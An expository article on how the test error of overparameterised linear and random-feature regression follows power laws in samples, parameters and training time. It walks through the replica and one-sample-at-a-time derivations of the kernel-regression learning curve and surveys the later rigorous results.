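# Power-law test error in overparameterised linear regression: the statistical-physics derivations and the proofs that followed

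## What does the theory try to predict, and in what model?

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input variables, with weights chosen to make the squared error small on a set of labelled examples. In the overparameterised case, the weights outnumber the examples, so infinitely many choices of weights fit the examples exactly, and the result depends on which one the fitting procedure selects. The theory tries to predict the test error, which is the average squared error on new examples from the same source.

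Between 2019 and 2024, physicists and machine-learning theorists calculated how the test error of such models shrinks as the number of examples, the number of weights or the training time grows. Under certain assumptions about the data, they found that the error follows a power law. It is proportional to a fixed negative power of the quantity being increased, so each doubling of that quantity cuts the error by the same fraction. Most of these calculations used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and theorems followed from 2022 on.

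### The regression model

An input $x$ is a random vector with $d$ coordinates and mean zero, and most of the papers assume it is Gaussian. All the formulas below use axes aligned with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of $x$. The coordinates along these axes are uncorrelated, and the variance along the $k$-th axis is the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, with $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$.

The labels come from a linear function, the teacher, plus random label noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$:

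$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k x_k + \varepsilon .$$

A second linear function, the student, is trained to recover the teacher from $n$ labelled samples. Its inputs are the $m$ features $Ax$, where $A$ is an $m \times d$ matrix of independent random numbers, so each feature is a random mixture of all $d$ coordinates. The student's prediction is $f(x) = \theta \cdot Ax$, and training adjusts only the $m$ parameters in $\theta$. In the original coordinates, the student's weight vector is $\hat w = A^\top \theta$, which is confined to a random $m$-dimensional subspace. When $m$ is smaller than $d$, the teacher almost never lies in that subspace, so some error remains however many samples there are.

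The random projection represents the finite size of a neural network. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the "lazy" regime, in which a network's weights barely move during training and it behaves like a linear model on fixed features. The features of a finite network are then combinations of those of an infinitely wide one. These combinations are generally unknown for a real network. Bordelon and colleagues choose random ones because they are tractable and because the model approaches the infinitely wide network as $m$ grows. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, use the same construction and call it a sketch.

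Ridge regression fits the student by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \delta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \theta_j^2 .$$

The ridge $\delta$ penalises large parameters. In the ridgeless limit, $\delta \to 0$, a student with $m \ge n$ fits the training data exactly, using the smallest parameters that do so. Gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ reaches the same solution if it runs for long enough. Stopping it at a finite time $t$ gives a different student, so the solution also depends on training time. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) averages the squared errors over the samples, whereas the formula above sums them, so its ridge equals $\delta/n$. A ridge that stays constant as $n$ grows in one convention therefore changes with $n$ in the other.

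The test error is $\sigma^2$, which no student can remove, plus the excess error

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \lambda_k \,(w_k - \hat w_k)^2 .$$

An error in the student's weight along direction $k$ adds to the test error in proportion to the variance of the data along that direction. An untrained student with $\hat w = 0$ has excess error $\sum_k \lambda_k w_k^2$, so $\lambda_k w_k^2$ measures the signal along direction $k$.

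### Why power laws became a question

The interest in exponents came from measurements on neural networks. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted the test loss of transformer language models, across a wide range of sizes, with a single formula, which Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, take as their starting point:

$$L(m,n) = \left[\left(\frac{m_c}{m}\right)^{a_m/a_n} + \frac{n_c}{n}\right]^{a_n},$$

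with $m_c$, $n_c$, $a_m$ and $a_n$ as fitted constants. With unlimited data the loss falls as $m^{-a_m}$. With a fixed amount of data it falls at first and then levels off at a plateau that only more data can lower. Both exponents were below 0.1, according to the review by Atanasov and colleagues. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a constant plus one power of each resource and, as Lin and colleagues report, estimated exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data; a re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024 gave 0.35 and 0.37. Such fits leave open where the exponents come from. They also sit badly with standard learning theory, whose bounds contain a variance term that grows with the number of parameters, while the fitted formulas have no such term. A linear model is simple enough to calculate with, and it shows the right behaviour: in simulations with a well-chosen ridge,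 Maloney and colleagues found both the power law and the plateau.

### The two decay assumptions and their many names

The derivations put power laws in and get power laws out. They assume that both the variance of the data and the signal decay as powers of the index:

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_k w_k^2 \propto k^{-\beta}, \qquad \alpha > 1,\ \beta > 1 .$$

The spectral exponent $\alpha$ depends only on the inputs, while the task exponent $\beta$ depends on both the inputs and the teacher. A larger $\beta$ means an easier task, because more of the signal lies in the leading directions. Requiring both exponents to exceed 1 keeps the total variance and the total signal finite as $d$ goes to infinity. The two power-law assumptions imply $w_k^2 \propto k^{\alpha-\beta}$. For an isotropic teacher, whose weights have the same average size in every direction, $\beta = \alpha$.

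Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, and Maloney and colleagues treat only isotropic teachers, so a single exponent describes their whole problem. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, use two assumptions from the statistical literature. The capacity condition bounds the decay of the spectrum, and the source condition, with exponent $r$, bounds the decay of the teacher. Defilippis and colleagues take the case where the exponents are exactly at the boundary, which gives the power laws above with $\beta = 1 + 2\alpha r$. For infinite $d$, the teacher's squared weights have a finite sum when $r$ is above $1/2$ (equivalently, $\beta > \alpha + 1$) but not when it is below, as is always the case for isotropic teachers.

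| Paper | Samples $n$ | Parameters $m$ | Directions $d$ | Training | Spectral exponent $\alpha$ | Task exponent $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues | $D$ | $P$ | $S$ | to convergence | $1+\alpha_K$ | $1+\alpha_K$ |
| Maloney and colleagues | $T$ | $N$ | $M$ | to convergence | $1+\alpha$ (their $\alpha$) | $1+\alpha$ (their $\alpha$) |
| Bordelon and colleagues | $P$ | $N$ | $M$ | for time $t$ | $b$ | $a$ |
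| Lin and colleagues | $N$ | $M$ | $d$, possibly infinite | one step per sample | $a$ | $b$ |
| Defilippis and colleagues | $n$ | $p$ | infinite | exact ridge solution | $\alpha$ | $1+2\alpha r$ |
| Atanasov and colleagues | $P$ | $N$ | $D$ | exact ridge solution | $\alpha$ | $1+2\alpha r$ |

The papers use the same letters for different quantities. Bordelon and colleagues write $a$ for the task and $b$ for the spectrum, while Lin and colleagues do the reverse. $N$ is the number of parameters in one of these two papers and the number of samples in the other. $P$ is the number of parameters for Bahri and colleagues and the number of samples for Bordelon and colleagues. Conventions for constants also vary (Bahri and colleagues put a factor of one half in the loss and give the teacher's weights variance $1/d$), but these affect only the prefactor of a power law.

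### The claims

Call a resource the bottleneck if it is finite while the other two are infinite. Bordelon and colleagues give a power law for each of the three bottlenecks. For all but the easiest tasks these are

$$E \propto n^{-(\beta-1)}, \qquad E \propto m^{-(\beta-1)}, \qquad E \propto t^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}.$$

The law for $n$ assumes noiseless labels, because a student that fits noisy labels exactly also fits the noise. For isotropic teachers, the first two exponents become $\alpha - 1$, a result Bahri and colleagues had obtained three years earlier.

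The same reasoning explains all three formulas. A finite resource lets the student learn only about the first $K$ directions, and the signal in the remaining ones adds up to about $K^{-(\beta-1)}$. How fast $K$ grows depends on the resource. In one simulation by Bordelon and colleagues, $\alpha = 1.25$ and $\beta = 1.5$, so the exponents are 0.5 for samples, 0.5 for parameters and 0.4 for time. Halving the error then takes four times the samples or four times the parameters, but about 5.7 times the training time. This difference is the main practical prediction of their paper, because it implies that a growing computing budget should go more into longer training than into larger models.

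The exponents stop improving for very easy tasks. Bordelon and colleagues cap the exponents for $n$ and $m$ at $2\alpha$, which applies once $\beta$ exceeds $2\alpha + 1$. The cap for $m$ looks too high. Defilippis and colleagues derive rates in which the exponent for a student limited by its parameters stays at $\alpha$ once $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha + 1$, and Lin and colleagues state their joint law for model and data size only for $\beta$ below $\alpha + 1$, where the papers agree.

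If $m$ is fixed and $n$ grows far beyond it, the error approaches a plateau. Bahri and colleagues argue that the gap to that plateau shrinks as $1/n$ whatever the spectrum. The same holds with $n$ and $m$ exchanged. They call this scaling variance-limited. When the growing resource is itself the bottleneck, the exponent depends on the data, and they call the scaling resolution-limited. Defilippis and colleagues instead apply "variance-limited" to the case of infinite data and finite $m$, which Bahri and colleagues would call resolution-limited.

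### Calculations and theorems

A heuristic calculation produces an explicit formula by steps that nobody has justified in general. The best-known example is the replica method, which averages over random data by computing with an integer number of copies of the system and then continuing that number to zero. Bahri and colleagues took a replica formula for the test error from earlier work by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan and extracted the exponent by replacing sums with integrals. Maloney and colleagues sum diagrams instead, and Bordelon and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, which tracks a few averages of the training dynamics over time. These calculations don't bound the distance between the formula and the true error. The evidence for them is their agreement with simulations, which is often excellent.

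In an asymptotic theorem, the test error converges to a formula in a stated limit, usually one where $n$, $m$ and $d$ grow in fixed proportion. This limit is awkward for power laws, because a power law in $n$ describes what happens as $n$ grows a thousandfold while $d$ stays much larger, and a fixed ratio $n/d$ rules that out. To recover the exponent, one must then let the ratio go to zero, a step the theorem does not cover. Defilippis and colleagues call the relative scaling of the three sizes "fundamentally artificial", since in practice it is hard to tell which regime a given dataset and model belong to.

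Finite-sample theorems avoid the problem by bounding the discrepancy at given $n$ and $m$. The one that Defilippis and colleagues prove has, under conditions on the ridge and the spectrum, the form

$$\bigl|E - E_{\text{formula}}\bigr| \le C \left(n^{-1/2} + m^{-1/2}\right) E_{\text{formula}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability over the data and the random features. That the bound is relative matters a great deal here. Suppose the true error falls as $1/n$. At a million samples it is of order $10^{-6}$, and a guarantee with an absolute tolerance of $n^{-1/2} = 10^{-3}$ would be worthless. Lin and colleagues prove a different sort of finite-size result, with upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor, which settles the exponents and leaves the constants open.

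Lin and colleagues describe the earlier derivations by Bahri's and Bordelon's groups as "statistical physics heuristics" that treat one finite resource at a time. This is a fair description of the power laws, but the mean-field equations of Bordelon and colleagues keep $n$, $m$ and $t$ finite together. The single-resource laws follow from these equations when two of the three go to infinity.

### Why the order of limits matters

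If the student has access to all $d$ directions and the labels have no noise, the samples determine the teacher completely once $n$ reaches $d$, and the excess error is zero. Sending $n$ to infinity at fixed $d$ therefore gives no power law. The power law appears only if $d$ goes to infinity first, or at least stays far above $n$ and $m$, and Maloney and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their model. Bordelon and colleagues work out both the proportional limit and the limit with $d$ infinite from the start, and find equations of the same structure. The equations are exact in the proportional limit, but when $d$ is infinite and $n$ and $m are large but finite, the error still fluctuates between draws of the data and the projection, with a variance of order $1/n + 1/m$.

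The order in which $n$ and $m$ are taken to infinity also matters. When the two are equal, the formula of Defilippis and colleagues grows as $\delta^{-1/2}$ as the ridge goes to zero, so the ridgeless error diverges. A calculation that sends $m$ to infinity first and then increases $n$ misses this peak, so its exponent can't be used to predict the error when an unregularised model and its dataset grow at the same pace.

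The least settled case is a ridge that goes to zero. With a positive ridge and $\alpha > 1$, the sums in the error formula stop depending on $d$ once $d$ is large, and Atanasov and colleagues regard the infinite-$d$ limit as justified. They write that it is not clear whether this limit can be exchanged with the zero-ridge limit. The claimed power law in $n$ for a student that fits its data exactly needs both limits.

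## How does the replica method give the test error for n samples?

Suppose the student has infinitely many parameters and trains to convergence, so that only the number of samples limits it. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived a formula for its average test error both with the replica method and by adding training samples one at a time. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) then gave a more general replica calculation that allows noisy labels. Bahri and colleagues later extracted their exponent for $n$ from this formula.

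Both papers treat kernel regression, which is ridge regression on features that are fixed functions of a raw input such as an image. The kernel determines the features and their variances. There are usually infinitely many features, and they play the role of the coordinates $x_k$ in the regression model. An infinitely wide network trained to convergence in the lazy regime makes the same predictions as ridgeless regression with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) found in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* that finite networks depart from this limit once the sample size is large enough, which in one polynomial task was near the square root of the width.

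### From the test error to a matrix inverse

Let $X$ be the $d \times n$ matrix whose columns are the training inputs. With $m$ infinite, the random projection no longer restricts the student, and the labels are $y = X^\top w$ because there is no noise. The ridge solution then misses the teacher by

$$w - \hat w = \delta\,(XX^\top + \delta I)^{-1} w .$$

Now divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that $\phi_k = x_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ has variance 1, and call the rescaled data matrix $\Phi$. With $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the excess error becomes

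$$E = \sum_{k,l} \frac{w_k w_l}{\sqrt{\lambda_k \lambda_l}}\,(G^2)_{kl}, \qquad G = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Lambda^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

$G$ contains all the randomness of the training set and does not depend on the teacher. Without data, $G = \Lambda$ and the error is the total signal $\sum_k \lambda_k w_k^2$, as expected.

We next average $G^2$ over training sets and denote this average by angle brackets. For Gaussian inputs the off-diagonal entries average to zero, because reversing the sign of one coordinate in every sample leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries involving that coordinate. The average error is therefore a sum with one term per direction. For other inputs the cross terms need not vanish, and Bordelon and colleagues warn that their absence may be an artefact of the approximation.

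A small device removes the square. Add a multiple of the identity inside the inverse and differentiate:

$$G(v) = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Lambda^{-1} + vI\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \langle G^2\rangle = -\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\langle G(v)\rangle\Big|_{v=0}.$$

What remains is to average the inverse of a random matrix.

### The replica calculation

The inverse of a positive-definite matrix $M$ is the covariance matrix of a Gaussian vector $u$ whose density is proportional to $e^{-u^\top M u/2}$. Taking $M = G(v)^{-1}$ gives

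$$G(v)_{kl} = \frac{\partial^2}{\partial h_k\,\partial h_l}\;\frac{1}{Z}\int du\; e^{-\frac12 u^\top M u + h\cdot u}\;\Big|_{h=0}, \qquad Z = \int du\; e^{-\frac12 u^\top M u}.$$

The vector $u$ is auxiliary. The data now appear in an exponent, where they are easy to average over, but they also appear in the denominator $Z$, so the numerator and denominator cannot be averaged separately.

The replica trick removes the denominator by writing $1/Z$ as the limit of $Z^{r-1}$ as $r$ goes to zero. When $r$ is a positive integer, $Z^{r-1}$ is a product of $r-1$ integrals of the same form. Together with the integral in the numerator, these give $r$ copies $u^1, \dots, u^r$, all with the same training data. Only the first copy has the source term $h \cdot u^1$. We let $r$ go to zero only at the end.

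The average over the data comes next. The samples are independent, so the average is the $n$-th power of an average over a single sample $\phi$:

$$\Bigl\langle e^{-\frac{1}{2\delta}\sum_a (u^a\cdot\phi)^2}\Bigr\rangle^{n} = \exp\Bigl[-\frac n2 \log\det\Bigl(I + \frac{Q}{\delta}\Bigr)\Bigr], \qquad Q_{ab} = u^a\cdot u^b .$$

The right-hand side follows because, for fixed copies, the $r$ numbers $u^a\cdot\phi$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix $Q$. This is exact for Gaussian inputs and an approximation for the features of a general kernel, where it relies on sums of many uncorrelated terms being roughly Gaussian.

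The copies are independent for any fixed training set. Averaging over training sets couples them, but only through the overlaps $Q_{ab}$, so the overlaps can serve as the integration variables. Bordelon and colleagues make this change by inserting delta functions that enforce the definition of $Q$ and writing each one as a Fourier integral over a conjugate variable $\hat Q_{ab}$. The integrals over the copies are then Gaussian and separate by direction, so they can be evaluated, leaving only the integrals over the two $r \times r$ matrices $Q$ and $\hat Q$.

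These matrices still have too many entries. The replica-symmetric ansatz assumes that no copy is special: every diagonal entry of $Q$ equals $q + q_0$ and every off-diagonal entry equals $q_0$, and likewise $\hat Q$ has entries $\hat q + \hat q_0$ and $\hat q_0$. To first order in $r$, the exponent is then $-rF/2$, with

$$F = n\log\Bigl(1+\frac{q}{\delta}\Bigr) + \frac{n q_0}{\delta+q} - q\hat q - q\hat q_0 - q_0\hat q + \sum_k\Bigl[\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda_k}+v+\hat q\Bigr) + \frac{\hat q_0}{\frac{1}{\lambda_k}+v+\hat q}\Bigr].$$

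If the exponent is large, the integral comes almost entirely from the neighbourhood of the point where $F$ is stationary, the saddle point. Setting the derivatives of $F$ with respect to $q_0$ and $\hat q_0$ to zero gives

$$\hat q = \frac{n}{\delta+q}, \qquad q = \sum_k \frac{1}{\frac{1}{\lambda_k}+v+\hat q}.$$

The derivatives with respect to $q$ and $\hat q$ vanish when $q_0 = \hat q_0 = 0$. This is expected because, without a source, each copy has mean zero for any training set, so two different copies have no overlap on average.

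Finally, let $r$ go to zero. The factor $e^{-rF/2}$ tends to 1, and only the source term survives. Differentiating it twice gives

$$\langle G(v)_{kk}\rangle = g_k = \Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda_k} + v + \frac{n}{\delta+q}\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad q = \sum_k g_k .$$

The average of $G$ has the number $n/(\delta+q)$ where the definition of $G(v)$ has the random matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top/\delta$. Replacing $\Phi\Phi^\top$ by its mean, $nI$, would have given $n/\delta$, so the randomness affects the average of $G$ only by increasing the ridge from $\delta$ to $\delta+q$.

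### The equation for κ and the error formula

Define the effective ridge as $\kappa = (\delta+q)/n$, evaluated at $v=0$. Then $g_k = \lambda_k\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$, and the condition $q = \sum_k g_k$ turns into

$$n = \frac{\delta}{\kappa} + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

The error still requires the derivative with respect to $v$. Raising $v$ changes $g_k$ directly and also through $q$. Write $s = n/(\delta+q)$ and let a prime denote the derivative with respect to $v$. Then

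$$-g_k' = g_k^2\,(1+s'), \qquad s' = \gamma\,(1+s'), \qquad \gamma = \frac1n\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2},$$

so $1+s' = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying $-g_k'$ by $w_k^2/\lambda_k$ and summing over $k$ gives the average excess error:

$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_k \lambda_k w_k^2\,\frac{\kappa^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}.$$

To use the formula, solve the first equation numerically for $\kappa$ and substitute.

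Bordelon and colleagues write the same result differently. They use $p$ for the number of samples, $\lambda$ without an index for the ridge, and $t$ for $q$, and their error in direction $\rho$ is

$$E_\rho = \frac{\bar w_\rho^2}{\lambda_\rho}\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda_\rho}+\frac{p}{\lambda+t}\Bigr)^{-2}\Bigl(1-\frac{p\,\gamma_{\text{theirs}}}{(\lambda+t)^2}\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{theirs}} = \sum_\rho\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda_\rho}+\frac{p}{\lambda+t}\Bigr)^{-2}.$$

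Since $(\lambda+t)/p$ is $\kappa$, the first large bracket is $1/\lambda_k + 1/\kappa$, and its inverse square is $\lambda_k^2\kappa^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$. The sum $\gamma_{\text{theirs}}$ equals $n\kappa^2\gamma$, so the last bracket is $1-\gamma$. Canatar and colleagues use a $\kappa$ that is $n$ times the one here, and their noiseless formula also matches after this rescaling.

### The calculation with students as copies

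Canatar and colleagues apply the replica method to the student instead of to a matrix inverse. They treat the ridge objective, divided by $2\delta$, as an energy $H$ and give each weight vector a probability proportional to $e^{-bH}$, where $b$ is an inverse temperature. As $b$ goes to infinity, the distribution concentrates on the vector with the lowest energy, which is the ridge solution. They add a multiple of the test error to the exponent, so that the error is a derivative of $\log Z$, and use the replica trick in the form $\log Z = \lim_{r\to0}(Z^r-1)/r$.

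This route is longer, but its variables have a direct meaning. Each copy is now a student trained on the same data. A diagonal overlap is the excess error of one student, and an off-diagonal overlap measures how much two students make the same mistakes. With noisy labels, both also contain the noise variance. At infinite $b$ all copies coincide and the two overlaps become equal, but $b$ times their difference stays finite and is the amount $q$ by which the randomness of the data increases the ridge.

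One of the saddle-point conditions, rearranged, is

$$E = B + \gamma E, \qquad B = \sum_k \lambda_k w_k^2\,\frac{\kappa^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2},$$

and solving it for $E$ gives the error formula again. Label noise would change the last term to $\gamma(E+\sigma^2)$. The calculation also yields the average student, the variance of its weights and the training error. Without label noise, the training error is $(\delta/n\kappa)^2 E$, which vanishes in the ridgeless limit, as it must.

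### What each factor means

If the sample covariance matched the true one exactly, ridge regression would shrink each teacher weight by the factor $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\delta/n)$. The average student of Canatar and colleagues has the same form with $\kappa$ in place of $\delta/n$:

$$\langle\hat w_k\rangle = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}\,w_k .$$

On average, the student recovers almost all of the weight in directions with $\lambda_k$ far above $\kappa$ and almost none in directions with $\lambda_k$ far below it. The recovered fraction falls gradually as $\lambda_k$ decreases, and is one half at $\lambda_k = \kappa$.

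The sum in the equation for $\kappa$ is a soft count of the directions the student learns. In the ridgeless limit it equals $n$, the number of samples, and a positive ridge reduces it by $\delta/\kappa$. The right-hand side of the equation decreases as $\kappa$ grows, so the equation has only one solution, and a larger $n$ gives a smaller $\kappa$.

Even with no ridge, $\kappa$ is positive as long as $n$ is below $d$. This implicit ridge comes from the many weak directions. The student depends on the data through the inner products between training inputs. Together, the weak directions add nearly the same amount, the sum of their eigenvalues, to the inner product of each input with itself, and almost nothing to the inner products between different inputs. Adding an explicit ridge of that size would have the same effect.

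The numerator $B$ is the squared bias, the error of the average student. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds the variance, which arises because different training sets produce different students. Since $E = B + \gamma E$, the variance is $\gamma E$, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the error due to the particular draw of the data. It is always below 1, because each term $\lambda_k^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$ is smaller than the corresponding term in the soft count. The variance is present even without label noise, because signal in directions the student has not learned still affects the training labels, and the student partly misattributes it to directions it can fit.

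The fraction of the signal that remains as error in direction $k$ is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\frac{\kappa^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}$. This fraction is smaller in directions with larger eigenvalues, for every $n$ and every teacher. Canatar and colleagues call this spectral bias.

An easy case allows a check. Let all $d$ eigenvalues equal 1 and let $\delta = 0$. Then $\kappa = d/n - 1$ and $\gamma = n/d$, and the formula gives

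$$E = \Bigl(1-\frac nd\Bigr)\sum_k w_k^2 .$$

The same result follows without replicas. The ridgeless student's weight vector is the projection of the teacher's onto the subspace spanned by the $n$ inputs. For Gaussian inputs of equal variance, that subspace has a uniformly random orientation, so the projection has on average a fraction $n/d$ of the teacher's squared length. The formula is exact for such inputs at every $n$ up to $d$.

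### Adding one sample at a time

The second derivation uses no replicas. Start from the matrix $G_n$ for $n$ samples, with $v$ included, and add one more input $\phi$. A standard identity for inverses gives

$$G_{n+1} = G_n - \frac{G_n\phi\phi^\top G_n}{\delta+\phi^\top G_n\phi}.$$

So far everything is exact. The difficulty is the average of the fraction, because the new input appears both above and below the line. Bordelon and colleagues average the numerator and the denominator separately. Since $\phi\phi^\top$ averages to the identity, this gives

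$$\langle G_{n+1}\rangle \approx \langle G_n\rangle - \frac{\langle G_n^2\rangle}{\delta+\operatorname{Tr}\langle G_n\rangle}.$$

Two kinds of fluctuation are lost here. The number $\phi^\top G_n\phi$ varies from one new input to the next, and the trace of $G_n$ varies from one training set to another. The size of the first effect is easy to estimate for Gaussian inputs, where $\phi^\top G_n\phi$ has mean $\operatorname{Tr} G_n$ and variance $2\operatorname{Tr} G_n^2$. Inserting the values that the final formula gives for these traces, the denominator has a relative variance of about

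$$\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1/2$ and a thousand samples, the denominator typically varies by 4 or 5 per cent. This estimate is only a consistency check, since it assumes the formula it tests, but it suggests that the approximation improves as $n$ grows and worsens as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The remaining steps treat $n$ as a continuous variable. The difference between $n$ and $n+1$ samples becomes a derivative, and $\langle G^2\rangle$ is minus the derivative with respect to $v$. For the trace $T(n,v) = \operatorname{Tr}\langle G\rangle$, the result is

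$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial n} = \frac{1}{\delta+T}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial v}.$$

According to this equation, $T$ stays constant along straight lines in the $(n,v)$ plane on which $v$ falls by $1/(\delta+T)$ for each added sample. Follow such a line back to $n=0$. There are no data there, and $T$ is simply $\sum_k 1/(1/\lambda_k+v)$. Hence

$$T(n,v) = \sum_k\Bigl(\frac1{\lambda_k}+v+\frac{n}{\delta+T(n,v)}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

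This is the saddle-point equation, with $T$ in place of $q$. The equation for $\kappa$ and the error formula follow as before.

### Ancestry

The result for equal eigenvalues is about thirty years older than the general formula. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, studied a linear student with $d$ inputs that learns to imitate a linear teacher. They found a sharp transition to perfect generalisation when the number of samples reaches the number of inputs, with critical slowing down of learning near the transition. According to the abstract of Krogh and Hertz (1992), *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, the transition requires training examples without static noise. Krogh and Hertz also analysed the effect of a ridge, which neural-network researchers call weight decay, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*.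 Canatar and colleagues recover these early learning curves by setting all eigenvalues equal.

Work on unequal eigenvalues began with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that treats the unknown function's values at different inputs as jointly Gaussian with a known covariance. Its average prediction is the ridge solution with $\delta$ equal to the noise variance. In 1998 Opper and Vivarelli, and separately Sollich, studied the case in which teacher and student share the same covariance and noise level. Opper and Vivarelli derived bounds on the error. In *Learning curves for Gaussian processes*, Sollich derived approximations from the eigenvalues and found that they were generally much closer to the true learning curves than existing bounds.

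In that matched case the average error is just the trace of $\langle G\rangle$, so the quantity $q$ is itself the learning curve:

$$q = \sum_k\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda_k}+\frac{n}{\sigma^2+q}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The effective ridge is then $(\sigma^2+q)/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $q$ is the current error and $n$ is the number of samples. The calculation does not require differentiating with respect to $v$ or tracking the error in each direction separately.

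Sollich soon dropped the assumption that the student has the right covariance. His *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* gives approximate learning curves for a teacher and a student with different spectra. For binary inputs of high dimension $D$, he found that learning proceeds in stages. At sample sizes of order $D^L$, the student has learned all the components of order below $L$ perfectly and is learning those of order $L$. He reported that a separate replica calculation shows the approximation is exact in this limit. In 1999, Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky had used the replica method to find similar stages for support vector machines, a method for classification. Canatar and colleagues cite that work for the Gaussian approximation to the features.

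The one-sample-at-a-time derivation follows a scheme that Sollich and Halees developed by 2002 in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, and the resulting total error agrees with Sollich's mismatched formula when the teacher's noise is zero. The main additions in 2020 were the separate error for each direction, the connection to wide neural networks, and an arbitrary teacher, which may be a single fixed function. In the same year, Jacot and colleagues reached much the same result using random matrix theory. They defined a "signal capture threshold", which Canatar and colleagues identify with their own $\kappa$.

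### The steps that are not proofs

Continuing the formula to zero copies has no general justification. The calculation gives a formula for $r = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ copies, and infinitely many functions agree at those points but differ at zero. For example, $\sin(\pi r)/(\pi r)$ vanishes at every positive integer but tends to 1 as $r$ goes to zero, so one could add any multiple of it without changing the formula's values at the positive integers. The convention is to pick the simplest expression, which usually works.

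Replica symmetry is a guess about where the saddle point lies. It is wrong in some physical systems, because the energy has many separate minima and different copies settle in different ones. Canatar and colleagues argue that it holds here because the ridge objective is convex and has a single minimum, so all copies must end up there. This is a good reason to expect symmetry, but it does not prove that the symmetric saddle point dominates the integral.

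The derivation that adds one sample at a time avoids both of these steps and reaches the same formula, which is decent evidence that the steps introduce no error here. It is weaker evidence for the formula as a whole, because both derivations neglect fluctuations in the same quantity. The replica method fixes the overlap $q$ at its saddle-point value. The other derivation averages the numerator and denominator separately, which treats the trace of $G$, the same quantity as $q$, as fixed. If its fluctuations mattered, both derivations would be wrong.

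Treating the features as Gaussian is harmless when the inputs are Gaussian but can fail badly otherwise. Urry and Sollich (2012), in *Replica theory for learning curves for Gaussian processes on random graphs*, write that approximations for functions on continuous spaces typically give only qualitatively accurate predictions and can "fail dramatically", for instance when the noise level is low. Low noise corresponds to a small ridge, the case that matters for students that fit their data exactly. In their problem the inputs are the vertices of a large random graph, and the number of samples at each vertex is random. A Gaussian approximation to the input average ignores part of that randomness. Urry and Sollich still used replicas but kept all of it. Their predictions agreed excellently with simulations where the older approximations deviated significantly, so the errors in that problem came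 from the Gaussian approximation rather than the replica method.

Sollich and Halees used an exactly solvable example to show that there is a limit in principle to the accuracy of formulas of this type, which use only the eigenvalues. Two input distributions can have the same eigenvalues but different learning curves. This limit does not apply to Gaussian inputs, because the eigenvalues determine their whole distribution.

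The remaining step is the saddle-point approximation, which requires a large exponent. Bordelon and colleagues call theirs a finite-size approximation. Canatar and colleagues let $n$ go to infinity, but with eigenvalues that shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and they work out the limit for two families of kernels, those with equal eigenvalues and rotation-invariant ones in high dimension. A fixed power-law spectrum belongs to neither family. Canatar and colleagues also take $n$ to infinity before taking the number of copies to zero, whereas the average at a given $n$ requires only the second limit.

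The smallest possible problem shows how much this matters at small $n$. It has one direction with variance 1 and teacher weight 1, one Gaussian sample, and $\delta = 1$. The formula gives $\kappa \approx 1.618$ and an error of 0.447, while the exact average, the mean of $1/(1+x^2)^2$ over a standard normal $x$, is 0.5. The formula is therefore about 11 per cent too low, which is closer than the derivation gives reason to expect with a single sample. With 800 independent Gaussian features, Canatar and colleagues found that simulations averaged over 15 trials followed the theoretical curves closely. Both 2020 papers report similar agreement on images of handwritten digits, whose features are not Gaussian.

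## Why does the error fall as a power of the number of samples?

The replica formula applies to any spectrum and any teacher, so a power law in $n$ has to come from the decay assumptions. Bordelon and colleagues put these assumptions into the formula in an appendix to their 2020 paper, where the number of samples is still the only limit on the error.

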